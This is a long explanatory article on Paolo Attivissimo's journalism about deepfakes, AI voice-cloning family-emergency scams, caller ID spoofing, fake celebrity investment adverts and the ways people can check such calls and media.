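# Paolo Attivissimo on deepfakes and AI voice-cloning fraud

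## Who Attivissimo is and what he has reported on faked voices and images

Paolo Attivissimo, born in York in 1963, is an Italian-language technology journalist, translator and hoax debunker who lives in Lugano, Switzerland. Most of his audience knows him through *Il Disinformatico*, the name of both his blog and his programme on RSI, the Swiss public broadcaster's Italian-language service. The title is a pun on *informatico*, a computer specialist, and disinformation. He has long covered online fraud, and since 2023 he has also covered images and voices that people fake with artificial intelligence, sometimes to steal money.

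### Career and outlets

In *About me*, the CV on his blog, Attivissimo dates the radio programme to 2006 and counts 18 books in Italian on computing and more than 100 articles for *Le Scienze*, the Italian edition of *Scientific American*. He made his name debunking claims on other subjects, chiefly the belief that NASA faked the Moon landings and the conspiracy theories about 11 September 2001. In 2016 and 2017 he advised the president of the Italian Chamber of Deputies on fake news. He also advises RSI and the Italian broadcasters RAI and Mediaset on media misinformation. The CV also lists unpaid work for several Swiss organisations to protect the digital identities of victims of violence against women.

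Attivissimo's work is reporting frauds and explaining the technology behind them, not audio forensics or policing, so his warnings are about as reliable as the cases he bases them on.

Attivissimo's worry about fakes predates generative AI. In August 2017 he told high-school students in Trento that "fake news hunting used to be a fun and light job" but had turned "dreadfully serious", according to FBK Magazine's *How to Shield us From Fake News, According to Paolo Attivissimo*.

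The programme's episodes have become shorter and more focused. RSI's *Jailbreak, hacking, Internet Explorer* (2020) is the page for a 26-minute episode on several topics, in a series RSI bills as being about hoaxes, scams and viruses. By spring 2025, episodes ran 11 to 17 minutes and usually covered one topic. PodcastAI's directory listing, *Il Disinformatico*, includes five episodes from April and May 2025, three of which concern AI: people who use chatbots as therapists, the AI functions that WhatsApp, Word and Google push on their users, and an attack on programmers who trust AI-written code. Each topic has a companion article on the blog with the text of the episode, which makes his claims easier to check than those of most radio journalists.

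Episodes were still coming out around the start of 2026. Rephonic's *Il Disinformatico*, another directory page, lists one on the abuse of the chatbot Grok and one on the San Francisco blackout that stopped Waymo's driverless taxis in the street. RSI still called him a colleague in May 2026, though this does not show that the podcast stayed weekly through the year.

He also writes Doppioclick, a column for ACSI, the consumers' association of Italian-speaking Switzerland. *Doppioclick 7.23*, for instance, deals with caller ID spoofing, which makes a phone display a number other than the one the call comes from.

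### Deepfakes and how a voice is cloned

A deepfake is video, image or audio that someone has made or altered with AI so that a person seems to say or do something they did not. RSI's short explainer *Cosa sono i deepfake* uses the word only for video in which AI has created some of the elements, usually the faces. The wider meaning is more useful for discussing fraud, because a phone scam can work with a voice alone. *Minaccia dei deepfake* (2026), a leaflet from the Swiss crime prevention service, Prevenzione Svizzera della Criminalità, includes images, video and sound recordings. The uses it lists include creating absurd comic scenes, putting a celebrity in an advert without consent, and simulating someone's voice to commit fraud.

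Voice cloning uses AI to produce new speech in a particular person's voice from recordings of that person. In the tutorial *Come generare video con voci clonate grazie all'intelligenza artificiale*, the Italian blogger Roberto Sconocchini shows that the user needs only a few steps. The user finds audio with no background noise or second speaker, extracts a clip of at least twenty seconds or so, and uploads it to a commercial speech service. The user then types a text, and the service returns a recording of it in the cloned voice.

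A typical voice-cloning system works in three stages. First, a neural network trained on recordings of many speakers converts the uploaded clip into a list of numbers representing the pitch, timbre, accent and speech rhythms that make the speaker recognisable. A second network uses those numbers and the typed text to predict, moment by moment, the sound frequencies of that voice speaking the text. The last stage turns the prediction into an audible waveform. Some newer systems merge these stages and continue the sample clip much as a chatbot continues a sentence. In a variant called voice conversion, the operator speaks instead of typing, and the software keeps the words and timing but swaps the vocal traits. This suits live conversation better because nobody has to wait for typing.

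Fraudsters can easily obtain voice samples to clone. Università degli Studi di Milano (2024) mentions video, audio and live conversation as sources, and reports a rise in scams in which the fraudster generates a file beforehand and sends it through WhatsApp or Telegram. Sending a voice message takes less skill than making a live call, since the sender can discard bad attempts. The clone reproduces a person's voice but none of their knowledge, so the operator has to supply every word.

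The skill required has fallen too. Regione Piemonte (2025) says in a public leaflet that cloning a voice or recreating a face was once complex and reserved for experts, but that anyone can now do it in a few clicks. This was not yet true of convincing video when Attivissimo began covering the subject seriously.

### 2023: from fake photographs to fraud

Attivissimo (2023) argued in *Midjourney 5, le foto sintetiche diventano perfette. Anche per le fake news* ("Midjourney 5, synthetic photos become perfect. For fake news too") that convincing fake pictures used to be hard to make. This was the text of his episode of 24 March 2023, nine days after the release of version 5 of Midjourney, a program that turns a written description into a picture. He pointed out that forgers have been altering photographs since the nineteenth century, but the work used to take time and talent and left visible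 traces. Digital editing reduced the work but didn't eliminate it. So most purveyors of fake news settled for a real photograph used out of context, and anyone could expose that with a reverse image search, which finds earlier copies of a picture online. The first deepfakes looked better, but a good one required computing power and a personal archive of images of the target.

Midjourney 5 removed the cost of faking a picture. It also made reverse image search ineffective as a defence, because the program does not assemble its pictures from pieces of existing ones, so there is no original to find. Attivissimo's example was a set of pictures of Donald Trump's arrest, which had not happened. Eliot Higgins, founder of the investigative group Bellingcat, had generated them with the program, and millions of people saw them within hours. Attivissimo thought they were still fairly easy to dismiss,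 because no news source, for or against Trump, had confirmed an arrest.

He also argued that once convincing fakes are easy to make, a person caught in a real and embarrassing photograph can call it synthetic. He added that the same doubt can help a victim, since someone facing blackmail over intimate pictures could claim they were made with Midjourney.

Attivissimo recommended checking sources and not believing a photograph unless a reliable source vouches for it. He acknowledged that reliable sources had themselves published fakes, including a supposed picture of Osama bin Laden's corpse. He had less faith in detectors, software that estimates whether a recording or image was made or altered with AI, because those he knew of were imperfect and few people used them. His second remedy was video, which he discussed under a heading that translates as "Videos save us. At least for now". In March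 2023, faking video well still took a lot of work, and the newest text-to-video service, Runway's Gen-2, produced three rudimentary seconds at a time.

Attivissimo knew that the hedge in that heading mattered. A few paragraphs later, he wrote that video, too, could no longer count as objective proof unless extremely reliable sources, perhaps several of them, authenticated it. That advice still holds, but a listener who had taken away only "trust the video" would have been badly served within a couple of years.

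That episode is mainly about propagandists and people who live off advertising on invented news, and hardly mentions fraud against individuals. But three months later, in *Gli orrori annunciati dell’IA diventano realtà. Come reagire?* ("The foretold horrors of AI become reality. How to react?"), the text of the 30 June episode, Attivissimo (2023) said that the feared identity frauds based on synthetic images were now happening. He called this and two other recent cases an urgent alarm bell. The others were disinformation sites earning millions from machine-written falsehoods, and software-generated images of child abuse so numerous that they overwhelmed the people trying to stem them. He said politicians were looking into all this at their usual pace while the harm was already serious, and asked whether anyone could do more than join a "tedious chorus" of well-deserved we-told-you-so's.

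A subscriber posted the opening of the episode to the Nexa mailing list, an Italian forum on internet policy hosted by the Politecnico di Torino, where it met with scepticism. Fabio Alemagna replied that there were already millions of cases of identity theft a year worldwide and that he had seen no evidence that the problem was getting significantly worse. Another subscriber, who said he had not listened to the podcast and did not intend to, added that ordinary phishing (tricking people into handing over their credentials) was enough to steal an identity because digital identity worked so poorly.

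Alemagna's objection has some force. A few cases can show that a kind of fraud exists, but not that fraud as a whole has grown, and a criminal who can get the money with a plain text message has no reason to bother with synthetic faces. But Attivissimo's claim in the episode's opening was more modest than the one Alemagna attacked. He said that a predicted abuse had begun, which one well-documented case is enough to prove. Whether this abuse adds to total fraud or only replaces older methods is a separate question, and an alarming title does not help listeners distinguish the two.

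### 2024: the voice that resembled Scarlett Johansson's

Both of those episodes were about pictures. The episode of 24 May 2024 covered voices and the rules on using and imitating them, through the allegation that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had copied the actor Scarlett Johansson's voice.

The dispute, then four days old, was over Sky, one of five voices ChatGPT could use to talk to its users. Johansson found it "eerily similar" to her own. On 20 May OpenAI announced that it was pausing Sky, the Associated Press reported (Grantham-Philips, 2024). Johansson then said in a statement that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had asked her the previous September to voice the system, and that her lawyer had contacted him before the company took Sky down (Gerut, 2024, *Scarlett Johansson said she was forced to hire legal counsel*).

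OpenAI apparently did not clone Johansson's voice, though that sequence of events made it natural to think so. Slashdot's *OpenAI Didn't Copy Scarlett Johansson's Voice for ChatGPT, Records Show* summarises a press report on records showing that the company had not copied her voice. If so, this was not voice cloning in the sense defined above, but a resemblance strong enough to persuade Johansson, the person best placed to judge. Fraud victims who say that a caller had their son's or sister's voice are offering the same type of evidence, and we can't tell from that alone whether the voice was a clone or a good mimic.

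Slashdot also reported the view of Alexandra Roberts, a professor of law and media at Northeastern University, that Johansson probably had no case once OpenAI had stopped using Sky and promised not to use it again. This was partly because damages from something that was only a demonstration would be very hard to show. The rules have since changed, at least in Italy. Famiglia Cristiana's *Voce e intelligenza artificiale, come difendersi dai deepfake* lists new provisions on deepfakes and a sound trademark belonging to the prime minister, Giorgia Meloni, among the legal protections for a voice. Such rights give well-known people a claim to enforce against an identifiable company, but they are much less useful against telephone swindlers, who are already breaking the law and try not to be found.

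### 2025 and 2026: Grok, and a more practical tone

Around the start of 2026, *Il Disinformatico* discussed Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's social network X. According to the description in Rephonic, Grok lacks the restrictions of other image generators, and thousands of users are exploiting it to create terrible images of violence and abuse, mostly of women and minors.

Other accounts from the same weeks support his. On 8 January *AI tool Grok used to create child sexual abuse imagery, watchdog says* (Internet Watch Foundation, 2026) reported that analysts at the British charity had found criminal images of children aged 11 to 13 that appeared to come from the tool. In *Chatbot-driven sexual abuse?*, an expert comment from Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, Fedorczyk (2026) noted that Grok had produced sexualised pictures of women and children in response to simple requests, and argued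 that developers should build in safeguards from the start. On 15 January X said it had introduced technical measures to stop users from editing pictures of real people to show them in clothing such as bikinis, according to *X announces measures to prevent Grok from stripping images of real people* (LaPresse, 2026).

This was abuse rather than fraud, but it tests two things he had said in 2023. He had said that faking a particular person required a good number of photographs of that person's face and a fairly powerful home computer. With Grok a user needed only a picture and a sentence, so private individuals were now as exposed as politicians. He had also argued in the Midjourney episode that even infallible filters would not solve the problem, because people could run similar software at home, beyond anyone's control. That remains true of a determined offender, but the Grok affair suggests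 he underestimated filters, since the scale of the abuse came from one popular service that had left them out, while the other generators he compared it with had restrictions.

Attivissimo also sees benefits in AI. In a talk abstract on *Paolo Attivissimo*, his speaker's page at the European Council of Skeptical Organisations (ECSO), he grants that AI can generate fake content on a massive scale but argues that, with new skills and openness about its use, it can help journalists detect and report fakes. On 4 May 2026 he discussed AI for forty minutes as a guest on the RSI programme *Millevoci*. The description of RSI's *Quello che non sapevamo sulle AI* (2026) ("What we didn't know about AIs") mentions lesser-known facts about "machines that learn" and reflections on how people use them, but not deepfakes.

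His assessment of the danger changed most between March and June 2023, when identity fraud with synthetic images went from something people feared to something he reported as happening. His later episodes cover voices and the abuse of private individuals, and seem to extend that judgement more than revise it. Meanwhile, the checks a listener can rely on have dwindled. His March 2023 article had already ruled out the trained eye and the reverse image search, and warned that video might stop being reliable too. That leaves checking the source, which works for a picture of a president's arrest because newsrooms would have reported the arrest. Nobody reports on a phone call from a relative in trouble, so the person who receives one has to find some other way to check it.

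## Phone calls in a familiar voice and how to check them

In November 2026 an Italian pensioner sent fraudsters a bank transfer after a phone call in a voice like his daughter's, according to Zazoom's *‘Clonano’ la voce della figlia per farsi fare un bonifico-truffa* (2026), which summarises a report in the newspaper *La Nazione*. In a family emergency scam like this one, a fraudster calls or messages, posing as a relative in trouble or as someone helping one, and asks for money. Swiss police call it a "shock call", and Prevenzione Svizzera della Criminalità's *Riappendete subito!* (2023) ("Hang up at once!") describes it as a particularly aggressive kind of telephone fraud. The scam is older than voice cloning, which changes only some of its steps.

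### The steps of the fraud

*Truffe telefoniche nel ciberspazio* (2024), a report from Switzerland's federal cybersecurity office (Ufficio federale della cibersicurezza), says phone fraudsters either dial at random or first gather personal details from public sources, social networks and leaked data. Random dialling works because victims select themselves. ACSI's *Truffa del falso astronauta, come è possibile?* (2022), an instalment of the Doppioclick column, gives the same reason for why fake parcel notices are often so badly written, since whoever doesn't notice the mistakes is the ideal victim. Fraudsters who clone a relative's voice can't dial at random. They have to know, for example, that a particular woman is a particular man's mother, and they need her phone number and a recording of him. The attempt fails if nothing public connects the two.

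Scammers can usually get a recording of someone's voice from what people post online, and according to the headline of Zazoom's *Così la clonazione vocale agevola truffe e frodi* (2026), cloning it takes three seconds of audio and €30. *Smishing e Vishing* (2026), a leaflet from Italy's university ministry (Ministero dell’Università e della Ricerca), warns that criminals can also record the short replies people give to suspicious calls, including silent ones. It advises hanging up without speaking. This is easy to do, but a holiday video is a much better sample than a muttered "hello?", and a careful parent can't control what a daughter posts.

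A fraudster can avoid a live conversation in the cloned voice by preparing a few seconds of sobbing and then passing the phone to a "lawyer" or "police officer", who talks in his own voice. The language of the call can reveal the fraud. In 2024 the Swiss office noted that fraudulent calls were generally in English, though callers who spoke good German or French were no longer rare. A clone speaking standard Italian would also sound odd to a family that uses dialect at home.

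A fraudster can disguise the number with little more than internet telephony, or skip this step by saying that the relative is calling from a police station. The caller then has to create urgency, with a story about an accident or an arrest. The Swiss office points out that people under stress have no time to reason about what they have heard. The attempt fails at this stage if the victim hangs up and talks to somebody else.

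Collecting the money is the riskiest part for the fraudster. A bank transfer leaves a trail, and the bank can sometimes stop it. If the victim pays in cash, someone has to come to the door to collect it. In VareseNews' *Hanno tentato di truffarmi al telefono due volte in due mesi* (2022), a reader described a call from a supposed niece who wanted €9,000 in cash and said her bank couldn't give her the money that day.

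### Why the number on the screen proves nothing

In 2023, Attivissimo explained caller ID spoofing in *La trappola delle chiamate perse mai fatte* ("The trap of the missed calls that nobody made") through the case of a reader he calls Giulia. For months, strangers had been ringing her mobile to say they were returning her call, but she had never phoned them. Her call log and bill showed no calls to them, and her operator could not solve the problem.

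Attivissimo thinks fraudsters were probably calling people with Giulia's number displayed as the caller's. Suppose they ring a man named Mario and he doesn't answer in time. His phone records a missed call from Giulia's number, so he rings back and reaches Giulia. If the fraudsters make many calls using her number, she gets many such calls. Attivissimo thinks mainly less experienced fraudsters pick a number that belongs to somebody.

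Fraudsters can fake a caller's number because, as Attivissimo puts it, the telephone system does not guarantee the number in any way. The number is sent with the call as data, and internet telephony lets the caller choose it. Text messages have the same weakness, so a fraudster's text can arrive under the name "SwissPost" or "DHL".

The phone then looks the number up in its owner's address book. Polizia di Stato's *La Polizia postale informa*, an Italian police warning from November 2023, notes that the display sometimes shows a real contact of the person answering. So a mother can see her son's name on the screen when a stranger is calling. Kübli (2025), in *079... un prefisso familiare, ma sempre più spesso falsificato*, explains for the Swiss crime prevention service that prefixes also no longer reliably identify the country and region of a call.

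Attivissimo thought a technical fix unlikely because it would require radical, coordinated changes to every telephone network in the world. Several countries have since adopted partial fixes. Since September 2024, Austrian operators have had to verify calls from abroad that show an Austrian number, and hide the number if they can't. Italy's communications regulator, Agcom, has told operators to block calls from abroad that falsely show an Italian number, with an exception for customers who are roaming, according to Ecoblog's *Telefonata dalla tua banca*. These rules make it harder for a foreign call centre to display a fake domestic number, but they don't stop a fraudster from showing a foreign one, as the Swiss office observes of the Austrian rule.

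When Mario rang back, he reached Giulia and not the fraudsters, a detail the column does not dwell on. Ringing a relative back works because faking a number changes what appears on the recipient's screen but does not divert calls made to that number.

### The fake Guido Crosetto

In early February 2025, fraudsters used a cloned voice of Italy's defence minister, Guido Crosetto, to ask some of the country's richest business people for money, supposedly to free journalists kidnapped in the Middle East. According to *Scammers clone Italian defence minister's voice with AI in ransom scheme* (D'Alessandro, 2025), the targets included the fashion designer Giorgio Armani, Prada's co-founder Patrizio Bertelli and Massimo Moratti, the oil businessman who once owned the football club Inter Milan.

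The callers used other deceptions besides the voice. VelvetNews' *La truffa del finto ministro Crosetto* (2025) reports that the calls came from faked numbers, mostly with Rome prefixes, and that the callers used lines such as "the Republic will be grateful to you". They also promised that the Bank of Italy would reimburse the money, according to nss magazine. Investigators said victims believed they had to carry out an order from the authorities, according to the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports on harm involving AI.

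Moratti made two transfers of just over €470,000 each to a Dutch account, according to L'Unione Sarda's *Fraud in the name of Minister Crosetto*. The fraudsters then asked him for another million, according to ANSA's *Crosetto fraud suspect has grave criminal record history* (2025). "These people are good," he said afterwards, in an interview quoted in VelvetNews' *Massimo Moratti rivela* (2025). Luckily for him, within days investigators had found nearly all the money still in the Dutch account and blocked it, and Milan prosecutors were investigating two foreign citizens, as ANSA's *Two probed over Crosetto fraud case* (2025) reported. At that stage Moratti was the only confirmed victim.

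The people who escaped did so without analysing the voice. Crosetto learned of the fraud because a businessman friend rang him. A man calling himself the minister's secretary asked the top management of the eyewear company EssilorLuxottica to ring back urgently on a Belgian number, as Crosetto was supposedly in Belgium for a delicate NATO meeting. The company's security manager described the attempt on television, and according to the AI Incident Database the company repelled it. Ringing that number would have felt like a check, but the call would have reached the fraudsters.

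On 16 September 2026 the defence ministry released a deepfake of Crosetto as part of an awareness campaign. In it the minister recalls Orson Welles's 1938 radio broadcast about aliens landing on Earth and warns of the traps of the internet. The video drew just under 160,000 views on Instagram in less than a day and about 25,000 more on Facebook and X, according to il Giornale's *Crosetto diventa un “deepfake” per mettere in guardia dai pericoli del web* (2026). The video demonstrates well how convincing a fake can be, but the campaign is chiefly about disinformation, and view counts don't measure whether anybody would now handle a phone call differently.

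### Do these frauds need AI?

VareseNews' *Sventata truffa telefonica su finto incidente* (2017) describes a phone call to an 80-year-old woman from a man who introduced himself as a lawyer. He knew her name and address. He said her son had had an accident on the way to Milan, was now at a carabinieri station, and had to pay for missing insurance and three fines. She asked how she could know whether this was true, and told him to put her son on or she would ring his mobile. The man replied that "we" would answer it anyway. A second person then came on the line, called her "Mamma" and begged her to pay.

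Somebody pretended to be her son without using any software. But the story supports the sceptics only in part, because the voice gave the fraud away. She did not recognise it, told the callers that they were swindlers, hung up and rang her son, who was fine. The false niece of 2022 explained her unfamiliar voice by saying she had a bad cold. A caller using a good voice clone needs no such excuse. The fraud is possible without AI, but AI removes one of the ways it used to fail. How much that matters depends on how well people can tell a cloned voice from a real one.

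In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (2025), Barrington, Cooper and Farid played people pairs of recordings and asked whether both came from the same speaker. When one was real and the other a clone of that person, listeners took them for the same speaker about 80% of the time. Asked whether a voice was real or AI-generated, they recognised the AI-generated ones only about 60% of the time, when guessing would have got half of them right. These were strangers' voices, so a mother might do better with her son's, which she has heard for decades. But the listeners knew they were in an experiment about voices, while she would be frightened and hearing only a few seconds of crying over the phone.

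It is much less clear how often fraudsters use a cloned voice. The Swiss cybersecurity office wrote in November 2024 that it had received relatively few reports of AI-based fraud, which it took for early attempts to find out what would make money. It added that AI use was evident in only a few cases, because it is often hard to establish. Over the same period, the office was dealing with a large number of much cruder calls, in which a recorded message claiming to be from the police told people to press 1. Reports of these calls peaked at more than 1,500 a week in early 2024. Much of the difference is probably economic, since fraudsters can play one recording to thousands of numbers, while a cloned voice is useful only against people who know the person being imitated.

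That assessment is two years old, and cloning has become easier since. Prevenzione Svizzera della Criminalità calls deepfakes a fast-growing phenomenon in its June 2026 leaflet, though that description covers images and video as well as voices.

Italian figures are more dramatic and harder to believe. Innocenti (2026), in *Truffe vocali con AI*, puts AI voice fraud in Italy at more than €269 million, up 1,300%. Zazoom reports in its headline that cases rose by 900% in a year. Ciacci (2025), in *Il crimine informatico è servito, truffe più facili con l'AI*, reports that Italians lost €181 million to online fraud of every kind in 2024. Innocenti's figure for voice fraud alone is about 50% higher. Either losses have risen sharply since then, or the figure includes a lot of fraud that didn't involve cloning.

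Individual reports have the same problem. On the day of the pensioner's story, Zazoom's *Con l’intelligenza artificiale simulano le voci per truffare* (2026) summarised another, about a woman who heard what sounded like her daughter, a student in another city, crying at a carabinieri station after a scooter accident. The headline attributes the scam to AI, but the summary notes that the available account does not specify whether AI generated the call. A frightened parent can mistake a stranger's sobbing for a daughter's or fail to suspect a clone, so counts based on what victims heard could be too high or too low. Cloning does happen and is probably increasing, but none of these figures shows that it is common in family emergency scams.

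### Checking a call

The person who answers doesn't need to know whether the voice is a clone. In an invented example, Anna, who is 78, gets a call showing the name of her son Marco. A voice like his says through tears that he has injured a cyclist. Then someone claiming to be a lawyer takes over, demands €8,000 within the hour and tells her not to hang up.

Attivissimo's own advice in the Giulia column concerns the first thing Anna notices, the name on her screen. He writes that the number can be faked, so we must not trust it blindly. This gives Anna a reason to doubt the call but no way to check whether it is genuine.

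Anna can settle the matter with an independent check, confirming the request through a contact or source that the caller did not supply. A fraud guide from the Italian bank BPP recommends hanging up and calling back on a contact one already knows. Anna ends the call and rings Marco on the number in her address book. The false display on the incoming call doesn't affect her outgoing one, so if he answers from his desk, she can find out whether the request was real.

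The easiest way for a fraudster to defeat this check is to talk Anna out of ringing Marco. The callers in the 2017 case tried this by bluffing that they would answer the son's phone themselves. Marco may also not pick up, which in her state of mind will look like confirmation. She then needs a second contact, such as his wife, his employer or the police station the "lawyer" named, on a number she finds herself. The Swiss office also describes malware that redirects a victim's call from her bank to a fraudulent call centre, and SIM swapping, in which criminals take over somebody's mobile number. In principle, either could put a fraudster on the line when Anna rings Marco. Both take far more work than faking a caller display, and ringing a second person on a different phone would avoid most of this risk.

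In a box beside Attivissimo's column, ACSI suggests asking callers for a number on which to ring them back, and says fraudsters won't be able to give one. That is too optimistic, since the Crosetto gang readily gave one. ACSI's advice to check that the number really belongs to the company or authority before ringing it is sound.

Looking up a caller's number helps only if one then hangs up and dials it, because fraudsters can display a genuine number. The Italian police describe fraudsters who display the number of a real police office and invite the victim to look it up online, where it matches. The Swiss office has seen the same trick with a public Interpol number, used on people who had voiced doubts in an earlier call.

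The Italian news site MalpensaNews (2026) recommends agreeing on a family password for emergency calls. The software copies Marco's voice but not his knowledge, so the caller won't know the word when Anna asks for it. But the "lawyer" can say that Marco is in shock or that the officers have taken him away, and a mother who hears her son crying may not insist. The password works only if Anna treats every excuse as a wrong answer. She may also have forgotten the word, or prompt the caller with half of it. If the family has shared it in a chat, anyone who has broken into one of their accounts can read it.

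If Anna and Marco have no agreed password, she could ask the caller a personal question whose answer is hard to find. The name of the dog or the street where Marco grew up may be on a social network or in leaked data, and the 2017 caller had correct details before he dialled. It would be better to ask what they ate together last Sunday, provided nobody posted a photograph of it. Real relatives forget things, particularly after an accident, so a wrong answer is weaker evidence of fraud than failing to give an agreed password. Even if the answer is right, Anna should not send any money because of it, and should still ring Marco.

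It is hard to work all this out while somebody is shouting about an hour's deadline. The 2022 Doppioclick column urges anyone who knows a person made vulnerable by loneliness, age or illness to warn them in advance, and repeatedly, about requests for money from strangers, and to put restrictions in place where possible. A family emergency scam doesn't sound like a request from a stranger, so Anna also needs to be warned about calls that seem to come from Marco. He could tell her now that if he ever rings for money, she should hang up and call him back, and that he won't be offended.

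## Fake celebrity endorsements and how to recognise manipulated media

A fake endorsement is an advert or article that falsely shows a well-known person recommending an investment or product. Anna can ring her son to check, but hardly anyone who sees Roger Federer recommend an investment online can ring him. The fraud behind a fake endorsement can last for months, whereas the callers in a family emergency scam want the money within the hour. The longer timescale gives victims more time to check, but it also gives the fraudsters more time to win their trust.

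### From the advert to the loss

In its June 2026 leaflet, Prevenzione Svizzera della Criminalità invents a man called Paul, who is about to retire on a very small pension. Online he sees an advert for an article in *Blick*, a Swiss tabloid, in which Federer reveals how he increased his fortune. Paul clicks and reads the interview on what looks like the newspaper's website. In it, Federer gives a link to the investment platform, where Paul can start with just CHF 250. But criminals placed the advert, imitated the *Blick* page, made up the financial advice and used AI to fake Federer's photo and video.

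The imitation page probably persuades more people than the advert does, because it suggests that a journalist has checked the story. It is also easy to make, since a browser must download a page's text, pictures and layout to display it, and anyone can save them and put them on another site. The criminals can't copy the address, but they can choose a similar one. In a column on holiday bookings, collected in ACSI's *Yuka, l'app-semaforo per cibi e cosmetici aiuta ma va letta bene* (2023), Attivissimo gives the example of a site called "booking-payments", which has nothing to do with Booking.

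The padlock that browsers display beside an address doesn't help either. It only means that nobody can easily read the data travelling between the user and the site, but almost 90% of users think it means that the site is authentic, as Attivissimo (2023) explained in *L'icona del lucchetto che inganna* ("The deceptive padlock icon"). Fraudsters' sites can have a padlock too, so Paul could see one while sending his data to criminals.

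The leaflet leaves Paul wondering about the CHF 250. Polizia di Stato's *Falso trading online*, a warning from October 2024, describes how such frauds usually continue. Paul fills in a registration form with his name and phone number, which shows the fraudsters that he believed the advert. A man posing as a professional broker then rings and helps him make the first payment, which is small enough that Paul may not ask anyone's opinion. Soon his account appears to be growing fast. After ten days it might show CHF 410. Nobody has invested anything, and the fraudsters can display any number they like, but Paul sends another CHF 5,000 and then 20,000. When he asks for his money back, the broker demands "unlocking costs". Paul pays those as well and gets nothing. Withdrawing a small amount early on would not have been a safe test, because a fraudster can afford to return CHF 50 to get the next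 5,000.

The form can do harm even if Paul never pays. In November 2026 a deepfake of Massimiliano Dona, the president of an Italian consumers' association, was promoting a gambling app. The headline of Zazoom's *Un deepfake di Massimiliano Dona promuove un'app di gioco online* (2026) calls the danger to personal data the real risk.

These scams often ask for a small initial payment, but victims can lose far more. Creatori di Futuro's *I "Signori della truffa" a cui Mark Zuckerberg non vuole rinunciare* describes a deepfake of Giorgia Meloni that offered earnings of up to €45,000 for an initial €240. Legge Zero's newsletter *Perché tutti dicono "skibidi boppy"?*, citing the *New York Times*, reports that Steve Beauchamp, an 82-year-old pensioner, lost more than $690,000 in 2023 and 2024 after a deepfake of Elon Musk promoted a fake investment.

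The Italian police received over 3,400 complaints about fake online investments in 2023, 12% more than the year before, with losses of more than €111 million. That is about €33,000 per complaint, and Polizia di Stato calls this the most profitable scam for criminals. These figures are now three years old and leave out victims who never went to the police. They also include people whom fraudsters approached by phone or on dating sites, perhaps without using a celebrity, so they don't show how much of the loss was due to deepfakes.

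In February 2024 police in Lazio blocked 473 websites, accounts and adverts that misused the brand of the energy company ENI and the image of its chief executive, according to Polizia di Stato's *Postale*. Many used deepfake videos in which he seemed to promote investments. Investigators also identified some of the people who had helped turn the proceeds into usable money. Identifying them probably matters more than blocking the material, because fraudsters can replace a website or an advert within hours.

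### Borrowing a reputation without AI

In early 2022, impostors copied the Instagram profiles of several radio stations and event organisers in Ticino. Attivissimo (2022), in *L'attacco dei cloni* ("Attack of the clones"), explained that they had opened nearly identical accounts with the same pictures to advertise a scam to the victims' followers. Copying an account is much easier than taking one over because it doesn't require stealing a password. The impostors didn't need AI either, because the radio stations had already published everything they used.

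Scammers also exploit the trust that private individuals have earned among people who know them. Attivissimo later described a woman who lost control of her Facebook account to thieves, who used it to claim that she had become rich through cryptocurrency and wanted to give her friends the same opportunity. She and her contacts reported the theft about a hundred times, but for a long time this had no effect. Five of her colleagues believed the posts and lost large sums.

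A deepfake adds movement and a voice to this kind of deception. That may persuade people who would have ignored a captioned photograph, but it changes little in the later stages, when a supposed broker on the phone takes most of the money.

### The platforms that carry the adverts

The woman's story comes from the episode of 10 November 2025, *Meta incassa 7 miliardi di dollari l'anno da spot-truffa, e lo sa* ("Meta takes in $7 billion a year from scam adverts, and knows it") (Attivissimo, 2025). In it, Attivissimo discussed a Reuters investigation into internal documents from Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. The episode is about scam adverts in general and doesn't mention deepfakes. But Attivissimo had himself reported fake celebrity accounts to Meta for promoting investments, and Meta had often replied that there was nothing wrong with them.

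According to the documents, Meta shows its users about 15 billion adverts a day that carry a high risk of being scams, and earns about $7 billion a year from them. Its automatic systems block an advertiser only when they calculate at least a 95% probability of fraud. Meta charges suspect advertisers below that threshold more. It also told its anti-fraud teams not to act against suspects if this would cost more than 0.15% of revenue. In 2023 users were sending about 100,000 valid scam reports a week, and Meta ignored or rejected 96% of them. One fraudster spent $250,000 on adverts in which he posed as Canada's prime minister and offered cryptocurrency investments.

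Attivissimo finds it hard to read all this without thinking of the word "complicity". Meta replied that the documents gave a selective picture. It said that user reports of scams had fallen by 58% in eighteen months and that it had removed over 134 million pieces of fraudulent content. Attivissimo pointed out that Meta had not said how many it had left online.

Attivissimo goes too far when he says that Meta's managers decided to do nothing. By his own account, they planned to cut the share of revenue from scams, illegal gambling and banned goods from 10.1% in 2024 to 7.3% by the end of 2025. That is a deliberately slow reduction, which is bad enough. The higher prices might put some fraudsters off, but they are unlikely to deter a gang that takes tens of thousands of euros from a single victim.

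How much better Meta could do depends partly on the technology. A member of the campaign group AI Forensics, replying to Attivissimo's text on the Nexa mailing list, said the group had found more than 3,000 pornographic adverts that Meta had reviewed and approved. When someone uploaded the same images as ordinary posts, Meta removed them. Pornography is easier for software to recognise than a dishonest investment offer, but Meta clearly had the means to block the pornographic adverts and didn't use them.

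Prevenzione Svizzera della Criminalità advises people to report deepfakes to the platform, while Attivissimo says that reporting a scam to Meta is very often a waste of time. Reporting takes a minute and may help, but it is not reliable protection. In a 2022 column on copied profiles, Attivissimo suggests that businesses report the impostor for copying their photographs, because in his view Instagram takes copyright infringement far more seriously than identity theft.

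He also recommends installing Mastodon, a social network without a single owner, alongside the Meta apps and gradually inviting contacts to join. This would spare them Meta's paid adverts, though people can copy profiles on Mastodon too.

### Looking for flaws

Much popular advice on deepfakes lists visual flaws to look for. In his March 2023 article on Midjourney, Attivissimo described how these flaws had changed. Digital editing used to leave parts of a picture at different resolutions, shadows pointing the wrong way and unnatural poses. Early AI generators produced monstrous hands, mismatched eyes and impossible teeth. Midjourney 5 then rendered hands and eyes perfectly and made the lighting consistent, so counting fingers was already unreliable by spring 2023.

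Fake video took longer to become convincing. In Tech Brew's *How scammers use celebrity deepfakes to target Facebook users* (February 2024), Alina Bizga, an analyst at the security company Bitdefender, described scam videos her team had found on Facebook and Instagram, with unnatural mouth movements and odd pauses. Even people without training could often tell they were fake, and the researchers had trouble with only one, a video of the YouTuber MrBeast.

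This did not last. When Google released its video generator Veo 3 in 2025, Ricciolini wrote in the business newspaper *Il Sole 24 Ore* that deepfakes now fooled even the most attentive observers. In March 2026 the Trento research institute FBK made the same point about both pictures and sound. Its *La sfida per l'integrità dei contenuti digitali nell'era dei deepfake* (2026) says that until a couple of years earlier, people could often sense a fake from a misplaced detail or an imperfection in the voice.

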